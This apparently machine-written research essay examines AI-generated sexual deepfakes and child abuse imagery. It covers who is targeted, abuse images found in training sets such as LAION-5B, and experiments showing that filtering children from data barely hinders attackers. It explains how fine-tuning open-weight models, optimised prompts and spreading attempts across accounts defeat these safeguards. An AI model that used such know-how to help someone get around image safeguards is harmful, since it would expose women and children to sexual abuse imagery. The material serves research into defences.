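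The age gap between the women and men in the images also points to demand. In Bouchaud's sample the median apparent age was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men, and Wagner and Cetinic found almost the same averages on CivitAI. Audits of ImageNet and of LAION-5B's re-release had found a similar gap in training data. But users on X usually chose a person by replying to a post, and the training data can hardly have made them choose younger women. A preference for pictures of young women may well explain the gap in both the training data and the generated images. Alternatively, the women who post photographs of themselves on X may be younger than the men who do.

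There is also some evidence of feedback. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded full models on CivitAI the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The models mostly drew women nude and men in professional clothes, and the contrast was sharper than in the Stable Diffusion models most of them were based on. The test was small, but it suggests that users start from a skewed model and make it more skewed. Of the models tagged "woman", 21% were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of the add-ons tagged "man". Wagner and Cetinic suspect that makers add popular tags to get noticed, which would reinforce the pattern.

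The suppliers on 4chan also influence whom others target. Sixty-one of them produced about a fifth of the fakes in the 41 days, and requests peaked whenever the most prolific one opened a new thread. Some accepted only photographs of private individuals, of young women or of Asian people. Such rules determine who is targeted regardless of what the model learned in training.

Feedback can explain why a difference grows, but not why it was skewed towards women in the first place. Demand probably existed by 2019, when people who made face-swapped pornography chose women even though the method also worked on men. Shultz and colleagues likewise treat sexual deepfakes as a new way to act on an old hostility to women in public life, which AI has made cheaper and faster to do.

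So demand probably explains most of the difference between women and men. The tools' abilities still matter, because access to a capable tool affects how many people get hurt. The share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), which attributes the fall to new safeguards. Demand presumably did not drop that far in two weeks, and some of it may have moved to Grok's own app and website, which still produced more explicit images.

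Two more tests would help settle how much a model's ability matters. Someone could count Grok's images by sex for the period when it undressed men more readily than women. If most of the victims were still women, the harm premise would be seriously weakened. AI Forensics could also repeat its experiment with one page that advertises good results for both sexes and another that promises nothing. If the share of men were higher on the first page, earlier users had been avoiding men because they expected failure.

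These counts provide little information about race. The 4chan suppliers' rules are evidence that some people deliberately target particular ethnic groups, but they don't show how many victims belong to each group.

### What a few photographs can supply

The original training data also matters less than it did because users can add to it. A model needs hundreds of captioned pictures of someone to draw them from a name alone. Some of the most popular personalised models on CivitAI used around 200 photographs, but many used only about 20, and in the 4chan study one photograph was often enough.

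Each of these steps made more people possible victims. A model that depends on its training data can depict only people who are already famous. One that needs 20 photographs can depict anyone with an active social media account, and one that needs a single photograph can depict nearly everyone. The 4chan study has some evidence that the change in method affected who the victims were. About 60% of videos, which users usually made from one photograph, showed private individuals, compared with 53% of still images. One image model with many celebrity add-ons was used for 36% of the fully synthetic pictures of celebrities but 18% of those of other people.

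In this case, what models could do did affect who was harmed, which supports a version of the harm premise. But the difference is between famous and unknown people, not demographic groups, and it came from better methods of adapting models rather than a change in the original training data.

Users can also fine-tune a model to draw bodies better, and only one person has to do this if others can download the result. Three of the 30 most popular add-ons on CivitAI only improved how models draw female genitals. Wagner and Cetinic don't describe an equivalent for men among the 30. This fits the demand explanation, since users improved the models where they wanted better results.

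In the 4chan study, two-thirds of the videos came from a single open-weight model, although its developers report having filtered all inappropriate content from its training data. Controlled experiments that personalise filtered models test the same weakness in filtering.

Fine-tuning takes some skill, but people can learn it from others online. University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes a study of more than 280,000 posts on 4chan and 78,000 on Reddit in which experienced users taught newcomers and answered their questions. Finished models are hard to withdraw. Of the sexual models that the researchers who studied 4chan found in one archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available.

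Wagner and Cetinic conclude that cleaning up the original data sets has "limited impact" on the harm that personalised models can do. Their conclusion is convincing about people who are willing to look for an altered model, but less so about those who would use whatever model is easily available, as many of Grok's users apparently did.

### Does absence from the data protect anyone?

Because a model learns from its training data, staying out of that data might make a person or group safer, depending on who they are and what the abuser already has.

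Keeping a nurse's photographs out of training data protects her only from strangers who know her name but have no picture of her. The people most likely to target her are former partners, colleagues or classmates, who have her picture and can use it with a model that has learned to draw women's bodies from images of millions of other women.

Removing a well-known actress's pictures from the training data, or her name from the captions, would mean that people could no longer generate her likeness without effort. It would stop few determined abusers, since they can find thousands of photographs of her to train a model with, and someone else has usually already trained one for a person that famous. In the 4chan study, the ten most targeted celebrities accounted for about 16% of all the celebrity material.

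Being missing from the training data is most likely to help women from minorities that rarely appear in it. An abuser can supply a woman's face from a photograph, but the model may draw her body, skin or hair less convincingly. Suppose it succeeds once in ten attempts for her and once in two for a woman from a well-represented group. The abuser would then need ten attempts on average instead of two. That may discourage a bored teenager who has to pay for each image, but someone with their own copy of a model would need only a few more minutes.

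Any protection a woman gets from her group being rare in the training data disappears if enough people want pictures of that group, because one of them can fine-tune a model and share it. Asian women are a minority in LAION-400M but are in demand, and two of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on CivitAI have tags for both women and "asian". To stay protected, a group would have to be both rare in the data and of little interest to abusers, and then the lack of interest would protect it more than the rarity. A poor likeness can still humiliate someone, and racist imagery doesn't have to be realistic.

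A group's absence from the training data harms everyone in the group. A teacher who wants pictures of local children for a reading book may get children who look as if they live somewhere else. If the few training pictures of the group mostly show poverty, war or pornography, the model will tend to reproduce those themes. Wagner and Cetinic cite studies in which image generators stereotype groups and favour Western perspectives. Poor results also hinder the teacher more than an abuser, because the abuser needs only one usable picture and can throw away the failures, while the teacher will probably accept one of the first few results or give up.

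This is a strong objection to leaving out whole groups, but it does not apply to individuals. The nurse loses nothing if a model cannot draw her, and she may have good reasons to keep her photographs out of a data set even if that protects her from very few people. For a group, the effect depends on which pictures are missing. If a filter could reliably tell them apart, a developer could leave out sexual images of a minority and keep the weddings, classrooms and street scenes, which would avoid most of the harm of excluding the group.

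## Children in the training data and the experiments on removing them

Leaving a whole group out of the training data usually harms its members more than it protects them, but children may be an exception. To stop people from using image models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), child-safety organisations recommend that developers remove pictures of children from any data set that also contains adult sexual content. Several large companies have pledged to follow this advice. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to get such material off the internet, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

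Few remedies would change a data set's demographic makeup as much as removing everyone under 18, so if changing the data can change the harm, removing children should have a visible effect. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiments on whether this works.

### Composition

U.S. law defines CSAM as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. A model could learn to produce it directly from abuse images in its training data. Even without such images, it could do so by composition, combining what it learned about children from family photographs with what it learned about sex from adult pornography.

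All training pictures adjust the same weights, so a model can use what it has learned about one subject when a prompt mentions another. If its training data contains thousands of penguins and thousands of people on bicycles, but no penguin on a bicycle, the model may well still draw one when prompted, because the prompt steers each denoising step towards pictures that fit both subjects. It can also fail, as the experiment with pianos and submarines showed, especially if one subject is rare in the data.

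If a developer removed only the abuse images, a model could still compose new ones. To prevent that, the developer has to remove either images of children or sexual content. Removing either also removes the abuse images, because they contain both. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children because it is easier to define who is under 18 than what is sexually explicit. An early model trained without images of people suggests that removing people of every age would probably work too, but few users want an image generator that cannot draw people.

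### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In June 2023, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff reported in *Generative ML and CSAM* that people were using open-source image models to make CSAM. Six months later, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel investigated whether such material had been used to train the models. Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B and found many hundreds of known abuse images.

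American law forbids most researchers to look at child abuse images, even to check a result, so the team compared image fingerprints instead. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from an image, and child-protection organisations keep lists of the codes of known abuse images. The researchers viewed no abuse content, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They sent links to an outside service, which fetched the images and compared their fingerprints with a list. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that may lawfully view the images, then checked the matches, Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The charity also checked unlisted images that a detection program had rated as likely abuse.

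The search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the team had examined more than 32 million entries. Those entries were only about half a percent of the collection, though the team had looked where abuse images seemed most likely. About 30% of the links it checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the search had found.

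LAION, the non-profit behind the data sets, withdrew them on December 19, 2023, the day before the report came out. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, not from Stanford. LAION (2024) then compared fingerprints of its images with more than 16 million codes from IWF and the Canadian charity, and with a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, or about one link in 2.6 million.

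The cleaned collection came out in August 2024 in two versions. One omits about 65 million of the original entries, and the other omits about 176 million, including most of the sexual images. Removing so many other entries also prevents anyone from finding the abuse images by comparing the old collection with the new one.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and cites it against claims of many thousands, but it limits only the number of links to known abuse images that exact matching can find. The lists did not include abuse images the organisations had not yet discovered, and an exact fingerprint no longer matches if someone has changed the image at all. LAION is probably right that many of the 2,236 links were dead by 2024, but some of those may still have worked in 2022, when developers downloaded images to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

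The withdrawal had no effect on models already trained on the data. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, and the Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safety measures. Runway, which released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

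### Did the abuse images give the models their ability?

Thiel's search established that abuse images were in the data, but not that Stable Diffusion needed them. The report, as quoted by 404 Media, says the images did not necessarily change the output drastically beyond what the model could produce by combining concepts, though their presence "likely does still exert influence".

The relative numbers of images support the composition explanation. If 7% of LAION-5B's images showed children, as in the smaller collection that Creţu and colleagues studied, it would contain about 400 million images of children, compared with a few thousand abuse images. People who post abuse images also seldom describe them openly, so the captions would do little to link them to the words in a prompt.

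Still, a few thousand images may be enough to matter. Verma and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion could learn a face from a few hundred captioned images. Some of the abuse images were also duplicated. In one stage of the search, 88 matches came from only 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Repetition makes a model more likely to produce something close to the original. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, warns that models can memorise training images and recreate them almost exactly, which would harm the children in them again.

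It is also unclear how many of the abuse images any particular model was trained on. Stability AI, the company behind most versions of Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B. Thiel told Hendrix that the first versions were trained on a broad section of the data, including images that LAION's software had marked as unsafe.

A direct test would compare what a model can produce when trained with the abuse images and without them. That would be illegal and unethical, so the images' effect on a model's abilities may remain unknown. Composition probably accounts for most of the general ability to depict child abuse, while the abuse images matter most for the children they show. Those children have a strong claim to have the images removed, even if removal barely changes what a model can do.

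### Later discoveries

Researchers and companies have since found abuse images in other training data. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection described its analysis of NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. It found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed known or identified victims.

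That is about one image in 1,000, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B, most likely because much of NudeNet came from pornographic websites. NudeNet is used to train detectors, not image generators, so its abuse images did not add to what any generator can produce. But the case shows that a tool for removing harmful pictures can itself be trained on abuse images. Of 50 academic projects that the charity reviewed, 13 had used the data set and 29 had used a detector trained on it.

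In 2025 Amazon sent hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse images in its AI training data to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. Amazon said it had removed the images before training, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Google and OpenAI had also found and reported possible abuse images in training data. NCMEC said companies other than Amazon had sent it very few AI-related reports.

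These reports are easy to misread because the NCMEC form has a single box for anything to do with generative AI. In the first half of 2025, 485,000 reports had that box ticked, and 380,000 of them came from Amazon. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images, but newspapers and politicians took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

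The reports are not a reliable count of abuse images in training data either. Amazon set its matching software to flag even loose matches, which it said produced a high percentage of false positives. It also told NCMEC almost nothing about where the images came from, so investigators could not act on the reports.

A proposed class action against xAI alleges that the company trained Grok on abuse images, including some that Grok had produced, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) adds the allegation that xAI deliberately designed the chatbot to produce explicit material. Another suit expanded in July 2026 to include Stability AI, over explicit material in the first Stable Diffusion's training data, as SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs*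 (2026) reported. These are allegations, but if the cases reach discovery, when companies must hand over documents, the public may learn more about what closed training sets contain.

### How many children can software find?

Fingerprints can identify known abuse images but not ordinary pictures of children, so a developer who wants to remove every picture of a child needs either software that can recognise children in any image or people to look at billions of images.

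*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) provides 10,000 hand-labeled images with captions for testing software that detects children in images. The labels count drawings of children and children who are only partly visible, as well as ordinary photographs. The best of the three detectors tested found 75.3% of the images with children.

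Creţu and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, then tested more than 20 methods. They used the same 10,000 images from the web collection CC3M and another 2,000 from LAION-Face, the part of LAION-400M in which software had detected a face. They tried programs that estimate age from faces, programs that answer questions about pictures, and searches for child-related words in captions.

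| Images from | What the best detector used | Images with children that it found | Images without children that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption only | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Picture only | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Raising the detection rate by the last few percentage points brings many more false alarms. On CC3M, adding captions to the picture-only method raised the rate by six points but tripled the number of false alarms. Another team had reported a detection rate of 99.0%, but its test left out drawings and included pictures of children only if their captions had words such as "children" or "family".

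The team filtered both collections with the method that had reached 93.9% on CC3M. On LAION-Face this method found 87.3% of the images with children, and the more accurate alternative would have cost too much to run on the whole collection. The number of child images that remained is the total number of images, times the share that show children, times the share that the filter missed:

CC3M: 2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × (1 − 0.939) ≈ 9,800

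LAION-Face: 34,325,695 × 0.119 × (1 − 0.873) ≈ 519,000

In CC3M, 41.9% of the images show people, and 16.9% of those show a child. Multiplying these shares gives about one image in 14 with a child before filtering, compared with about one in 170 afterwards. In LAION-Face, filtering reduced the share from about one in eight to about one in 48.

The filter removed about 617,000 images from CC3M, but only about 151,000 showed children, so about three-quarters of the removed images did not. A collection of two billion images with the same share of children and the same detection rate would still contain about 8.5 million images of children after filtering.

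Verma and colleagues' thresholds for learning a face give a rough idea of how good a filter would have to be. If a model could not learn to draw children at all from fewer than 500 pictures, the filter would have to find 99.7% of the children in CC3M and 99.99% of those in LAION-Face. No one has measured the threshold for a broad concept such as "child", and it could be quite different. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which pictures contribute to a model's ability to draw children, since a model may learn very little from a child far in the background.

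A filter's errors can also change the demographic makeup of the children left in the data. If a filter missed Black children twice as often as White children, the filtered data would have a higher ratio of Black to White children than before, and the model might keep more of its ability to depict Black children. OpenAI (2026) describes a new program for detecting CSAM and includes an evaluation by demographic group. The program detects abuse images rather than children in general, but developers of child filters could also report their error rates by group.

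### Defining success for an attacker

To measure whether filtering works, Creţu and colleagues describe an attack as a game. The attacker may first alter the model, if its weights are available. They then choose a prompt and starting noise, generate an image, and win if they judge that it shows what they wanted. The goal can be any image of a certain kind, or one that meets further conditions, such as the apparent age or identity of the child.

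If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The team measures difficulty by the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The number n is the smallest number of attempts that gives an attacker at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For example, if one attempt in four succeeds, n is 11, because ten attempts give a 94.4% chance and eleven give 95.8%.

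A model counts as secure against a given attack if the time needed to alter it, plus n times the time per attempt, exceeds a limit the developer sets. The paper suggests 20 years as an example. If each attempt took ten seconds and the attacker did not alter the model, n would have to be about 63 million, so the success rate would have to be around one in 20 million.

The researchers could not lawfully or ethically generate CSAM, so they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable someone is and how old they seem. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch with the same design as early versions of Stable Diffusion. They trained one model in each pair on the full data and the other on the filtered data, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. People rated how confident they were that each picture showed a child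 wearing glasses, and a picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

### What the filtered models could still draw

Filtering lowered the raters' confidence on a seven-point scale by 2.4 points for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model. But it would hardly hinder an attacker. With prompts the researchers wrote by hand, 12 attempts were enough on the filtered CC3M model and nine on the filtered LAION-Face model. Automatically improved prompts reduced these numbers further.

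| Model | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face | Average apparent age, CC3M | Average apparent age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | baseline | baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, hand-written prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | baseline + 1 | baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

The filtered models require only a few more attempts than the baseline. Needing 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success implies a success rate of about 23% per attempt, so an attacker would succeed after four or five attempts on average. A developer aiming for 20 years of security would need to make the attacker's success rate several million times lower.

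The children in the filtered models' pictures looked much older. After allowing for differences in style and quality, the gap with hand-written prompts was 7.9 years for CC3M and 7.3 for LAION-Face. With improved prompts, it was about 6.5 years for both. A likely reason is that detectors miss teenagers more often than small children, because a 16-year-old can look like a young adult. The model would then learn about children mostly from the teenagers who remain.

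Because of this change, the number of attempts understates what filtering achieved. A picture counted as a success if the person looked under 18, even if the attacker wanted a much younger child. Pictures of much younger children were presumably much rarer after filtering, though the study gives no separate number of attempts for them. The remaining risk may therefore fall more heavily on teenagers, whom the law also protects.

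The results are hard to apply directly to CSAM because the experiments used glasses as a stand-in. Sexual abuse is more complex to depict than a pair of glasses, and a filtered model might fail at it more often. Children wearing glasses are also common, so some of the pictures that the filter missed probably showed a child wearing them. The filtered models may therefore have seen the exact combination they were tested on, which would make the experiment a weaker test of composition than it appears. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ability may differ between glasses and CSAM.

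The small size of the models probably has the opposite effect. Stable Diffusion learned from a far larger collection, and Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well at that scale, because more child images would slip through and the model would be better at generalising from them. Their results somewhat support this, since the LAION-Face model needed fewer attempts than the CC3M model. But although filtered LAION-Face had 53 times as many child images, the success rate with hand-written prompts rose only from about 23% to about 30%. If the number of remaining images has so little effect, raising the detection rate from 94% to 99.9% might not help much either. This evidence is weak, however, because it comes from only two collections, which differ in many other ways.

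### Fine-tuning and personalisation

The team imitated an attacker with an open-weight model by fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, none of them chosen for showing glasses. This almost restored the lost ability. The CC3M model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The generated children still looked older than those from the unfiltered models, but only by about three years.

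Filtering had no detectable effect on personalisation. The team personalised filtered and unfiltered models on photographs of three child actors who had become famous after the training data were collected. Raters were about as confident with the filtered models as with the unfiltered ones that the pictures showed a child wearing glasses, and that they showed the right child. The team used ten pictures per model and five raters from among its own members, so it could have missed a moderate difference. But confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses fell slightly after filtering for one data set and rose slightly for the other, so the results don't suggest consistent protection.

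This matters for real victims because the abuser often knows the child and has a photograph. In the lawsuit SC Media describes, one plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a single picture of her.

Better detection would not solve the problem for open-weight models, because fine-tuning can add back what filtering removed. Creţu and colleagues showed this using a cartoon cat from the Pokémon games released in November 2022. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was released before the games, and the character did not exist when the model was trained. The original model never drew the character, even when the team tried 20 detailed descriptions five times each. After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

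The character's name contains the Spanish word for "little cat", which could have helped the model. The team therefore repeated the test with the letters of the name scrambled. At first the model learned to draw the character but did not reliably add glasses. With more fine-tuning, it succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

A cartoon cat differs greatly from a child, and only one researcher judged the pictures. Still, children might be easier to restore than the cat was, since a model trained on images of millions of adults has already learned most of what it needs to draw a person. More encouragingly, the written descriptions failed, which suggests that a perfect filter could protect a closed-weight model, at least for subjects the model cannot easily piece together from familiar parts. That protection may not extend to children, because a user could describe their general physical features.

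Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives closed-weight models limited protection and open-weight models none, though the conclusion about open-weight models holds only for people who use an altered copy.

For closed-weight models, the experiments tested filtering without the other safeguards that companies normally use. If filtering forces people to make more attempts, the provider has more chances to catch them. A provider that detects one attempt in five would catch 59% of people who made four attempts and 93% of those who made 12. Filtering could therefore be more useful when combined with monitoring than the experiments suggest. But people who make CSAM are already breaking the law and are often very persistent, and Creţu and colleagues point out that they can spread their attempts over several accounts.

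### Effects on pictures of adults and playgrounds

Filtering out children also removes whatever else is in their pictures. The team asked the models for a woman, a mother and a playground, 50 times each, and had people rate the images. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, but the filtered CC3M model was not. Every picture in LAION-Face shows a face, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed nearly all the playgrounds. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, so the model still had plenty of pictures of empty playgrounds to learn from.

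The filtered models drew women no less reliably than before and sometimes drew mothers more reliably, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers were simpler. But the mothers looked older, and the filtered LAION-Face model drew more of its women and mothers as paintings or in other artistic styles. These changes mostly didn't show up in standard measures of image quality because those measures average over many subjects.

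Some of these changes occurred because the filter also removed pictures without children. With a more careful filter that removed fewer of those pictures, the LAION-Face model no longer made mothers look older or images of women look less like photographs. On CC3M, however, the more careful filter led to new problems, with fewer recognisable playgrounds and more mothers in artistic styles.

The researchers also noticed, without measuring it, that the filtered models drew more mothers with head coverings. This could happen even if the filter did not use clothing as a criterion. Suppose that 10% of the pictures of mothers show a woman with a head covering, and that the filter removes 70% of these pictures but 90% of the others, because the others more often include a child. Out of 100 pictures, three with head coverings and nine without would remain, so the share with head coverings would rise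 from 10% to 25%. A larger data set would leave more pictures of mothers after filtering, but it would not restore the original proportions.

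## Filters for sexual and violent images, and which people they remove

When Creţu and colleagues filtered out pictures of children, they also changed how their models drew mothers and women. Filters for sexual and violent images can have a similar side effect, removing more pictures of one group of people than of another even though they don't target any group.

### What OpenAI's filters removed from DALL·E 2's data

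In a 2022 post about the training data for DALL·E 2, OpenAI described how it had filtered hundreds of millions of captioned images for graphic violence and sexual content. For each category, the company wrote a definition, collected a few hundred examples of images that did and didn't fit it, and trained a classifier on them. People then labeled images that the classifier had flagged, most of them harmless, and training on those labels reduced its false alarms. To find what the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, noted which known examples they tended to overlook, and searched the data for similar images.

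OpenAI set the finished classifiers to catch nearly every violent or sexual image, even if they also removed many harmless ones. It reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained GLIDE, one of its earlier image models, twice with identical settings, once on all the data and once on the filtered data. When prompted for explicit or graphic images, the filtered model generally produced milder ones. But it was also more biased. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated men almost exclusively.

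Because only the data differed, this is better evidence of cause than comparing finished models from different developers. But OpenAI gave no figures for the "ceo" images. It did count words in the captions, which the filters had not used, and found that filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

This gap is too small to explain what happened to the chief executives. If women had appeared in 20% of the pictures of chief executives, and the filters had removed women and men at these average rates, women would still have appeared in almost 19% of the remaining pictures. The filters may have removed female executives much more often than other women. Or strong guidance may have magnified a small change in the data, as it did in Roos and colleagues' experiment with digits.

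OpenAI suggested two possible reasons why the filters removed more images of women. The data may show women in sexual settings more often than men, even if both appear about equally often overall. The classifiers may also be biased because of how OpenAI built them or defined the categories. OpenAI did not measure how much each contributed.

### Reweighting

OpenAI then tried to restore the original proportions without putting the removed images back. It illustrated the idea with a data set split evenly between pictures of cats and dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain, and a model trained on them would probably draw cats twice as often. Counting each remaining dog picture twice in training restores the balance.

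Real data have no such labels for everything a filter might affect. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image x is

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) ÷ P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Images like it make up four times as large a share of the unfiltered data as of the filtered data, so each remaining one should count four times.

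In the cats and dogs example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so a good classifier would give a dog picture a probability of 0.6, which the formula turns into a weight of 1.5. A cat picture would get a probability of 3/7 and a weight of 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

This works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A very powerful one could learn exactly which images the filters remove. It would then classify every remaining image as one the filters had kept and give them all the same weight, so the reweighting would have no effect. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model so that it would detect only broad categories.

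After fine-tuning with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown bias. OpenAI also counted the caption words again, this time with each image's weight. The fall in "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and "man" went from a fall of 6% to a rise of 1%. (The post gives the two words in the wrong order at this point, but its earlier figures make the meaning clear.)

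Reweighting restores only the proportions of the unfiltered data, in which most chief executives were already men. It also can't help if the filters have removed every picture of a certain kind. Large weights could conceivably make a model more likely to copy its training images, since a weight of four has much the same effect as repeating a picture four times. In the same post, OpenAI traced its models' copying to pictures with many near-duplicates.

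OpenAI later made the people in DALL·E 2's default output more diverse without changing the training data. It used a new technique that applied when a prompt described a person but gave no race or gender, as in "firefighter". In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. The technique did not change what the model could produce on request.

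### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images for its next model and added narrower ones for the worst kinds, such as graphic sexual images and hateful images. This left more data to train on and reduced the bias against generating women, who had been overrepresented in the sexual images the filters removed. The system card repeats the two explanations from 2022, but does not report how many more images were kept or how much the bias fell.

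An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content. It also occasionally made suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, such as one about a picnic, and this was most noticeable for women. OpenAI did not compare this version with one trained on strictly filtered data, so it is unclear whether the looser filters were responsible.

OpenAI relied on other safeguards against these images. ChatGPT refused some requests, lists of banned words blocked others, and a classifier checked the finished pictures. If it found one too suggestive, the system generated a new picture, steering away from whatever had triggered the classifier. At release, 0.7% of the prompts chosen to provoke unintended suggestive images still produced them.

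These safeguards let OpenAI keep more pictures of women in the training data, but they may move the bias to the stage where finished pictures are checked. The classifier that checks them caught 93.9% of the suggestive images in one test and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless ones in another. OpenAI does not report these rates separately for women and men. If this classifier has the bias OpenAI suspected in its earlier ones, it will block harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men.

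### A model trained without people

Before DALL·E 2, OpenAI had tried a far more drastic filter, which removed every picture of a person that a classifier could find. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) worried that their model would make deepfakes and disinformation easier to produce, so they kept the full model private and released a smaller one trained on the filtered data.

The team set the classifier to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people, then checked it on another 1,024 images and found no misses. A check of this size cannot rule out a miss rate of about three per 1,000 images, which could leave several hundred thousand pictures of people in a collection of several hundred million. Even so, the model never produced a recognisable human when the team tried to get around the filter with adversarial prompts.

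The filters for children were much less effective, probably because those models could still learn from pictures of millions of adults. A model that has seen almost no people has no similar examples to draw on when generating a person. GLIDE's small size may also have helped the filtering work, since it had only 300 million parameters and was worse than the full model at combining unusual concepts.

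Removing all images of people from the training data treats all groups alike, but the model still produced some group stereotypes. It drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and for "a religious place" it tended to draw church-like buildings. The objects in the remaining images and the words in their captions still carried information about groups of people.

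Nichol and colleagues also filtered out hate symbols, but they trained that classifier on only two, the swastika and the Confederate flag. They expected it to have a strong American and Western bias. Symbols used against minorities in other parts of the world probably remained in the data. A filter can therefore protect some groups better than others even when it removes pictures of each group at the same rate.

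The model could also still edit part of an existing picture, and the team said this use needed further research. When the team paired it with an unfiltered CLIP model, it produced some face-like objects and hateful images. The release probably added little risk of this kind, because the same CLIP model worked about equally well with another image model that was already public.

### Stable Diffusion 2

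Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 with open weights in late 2022, so it could not rely on safeguards that run on a company's servers and filtered the training data instead. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes a detector that scored how likely each image was to be unsafe. The company used a cutoff of 0.1, which it called conservative.

Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornographic images. Unlike Creţu and colleagues, Stability AI removed the sexual images.

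The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people as a result. The company did not report how many of the removed pictures showed women. For version 2.1, it fine-tuned the model on less strictly filtered data, with a cutoff of 0.98, according to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face. A beach photograph with a score of 0.3 would have failed the first cutoff but passed this one.

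Versions 2.0 and 2.1 could both still produce nudity. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that version 2.0 generated nudity for some of the 4,703 prompts it was given from a standard test of inappropriate images. *MACE* (2024) reports how many exposed body parts software detected in version 2.1's images on the same test.

| Exposed body part | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Change |
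|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 266 | 177 | −33% |
| Male breasts | 42 | 57 | +36% |
| Female genitals | 18 | 9 | −50% |
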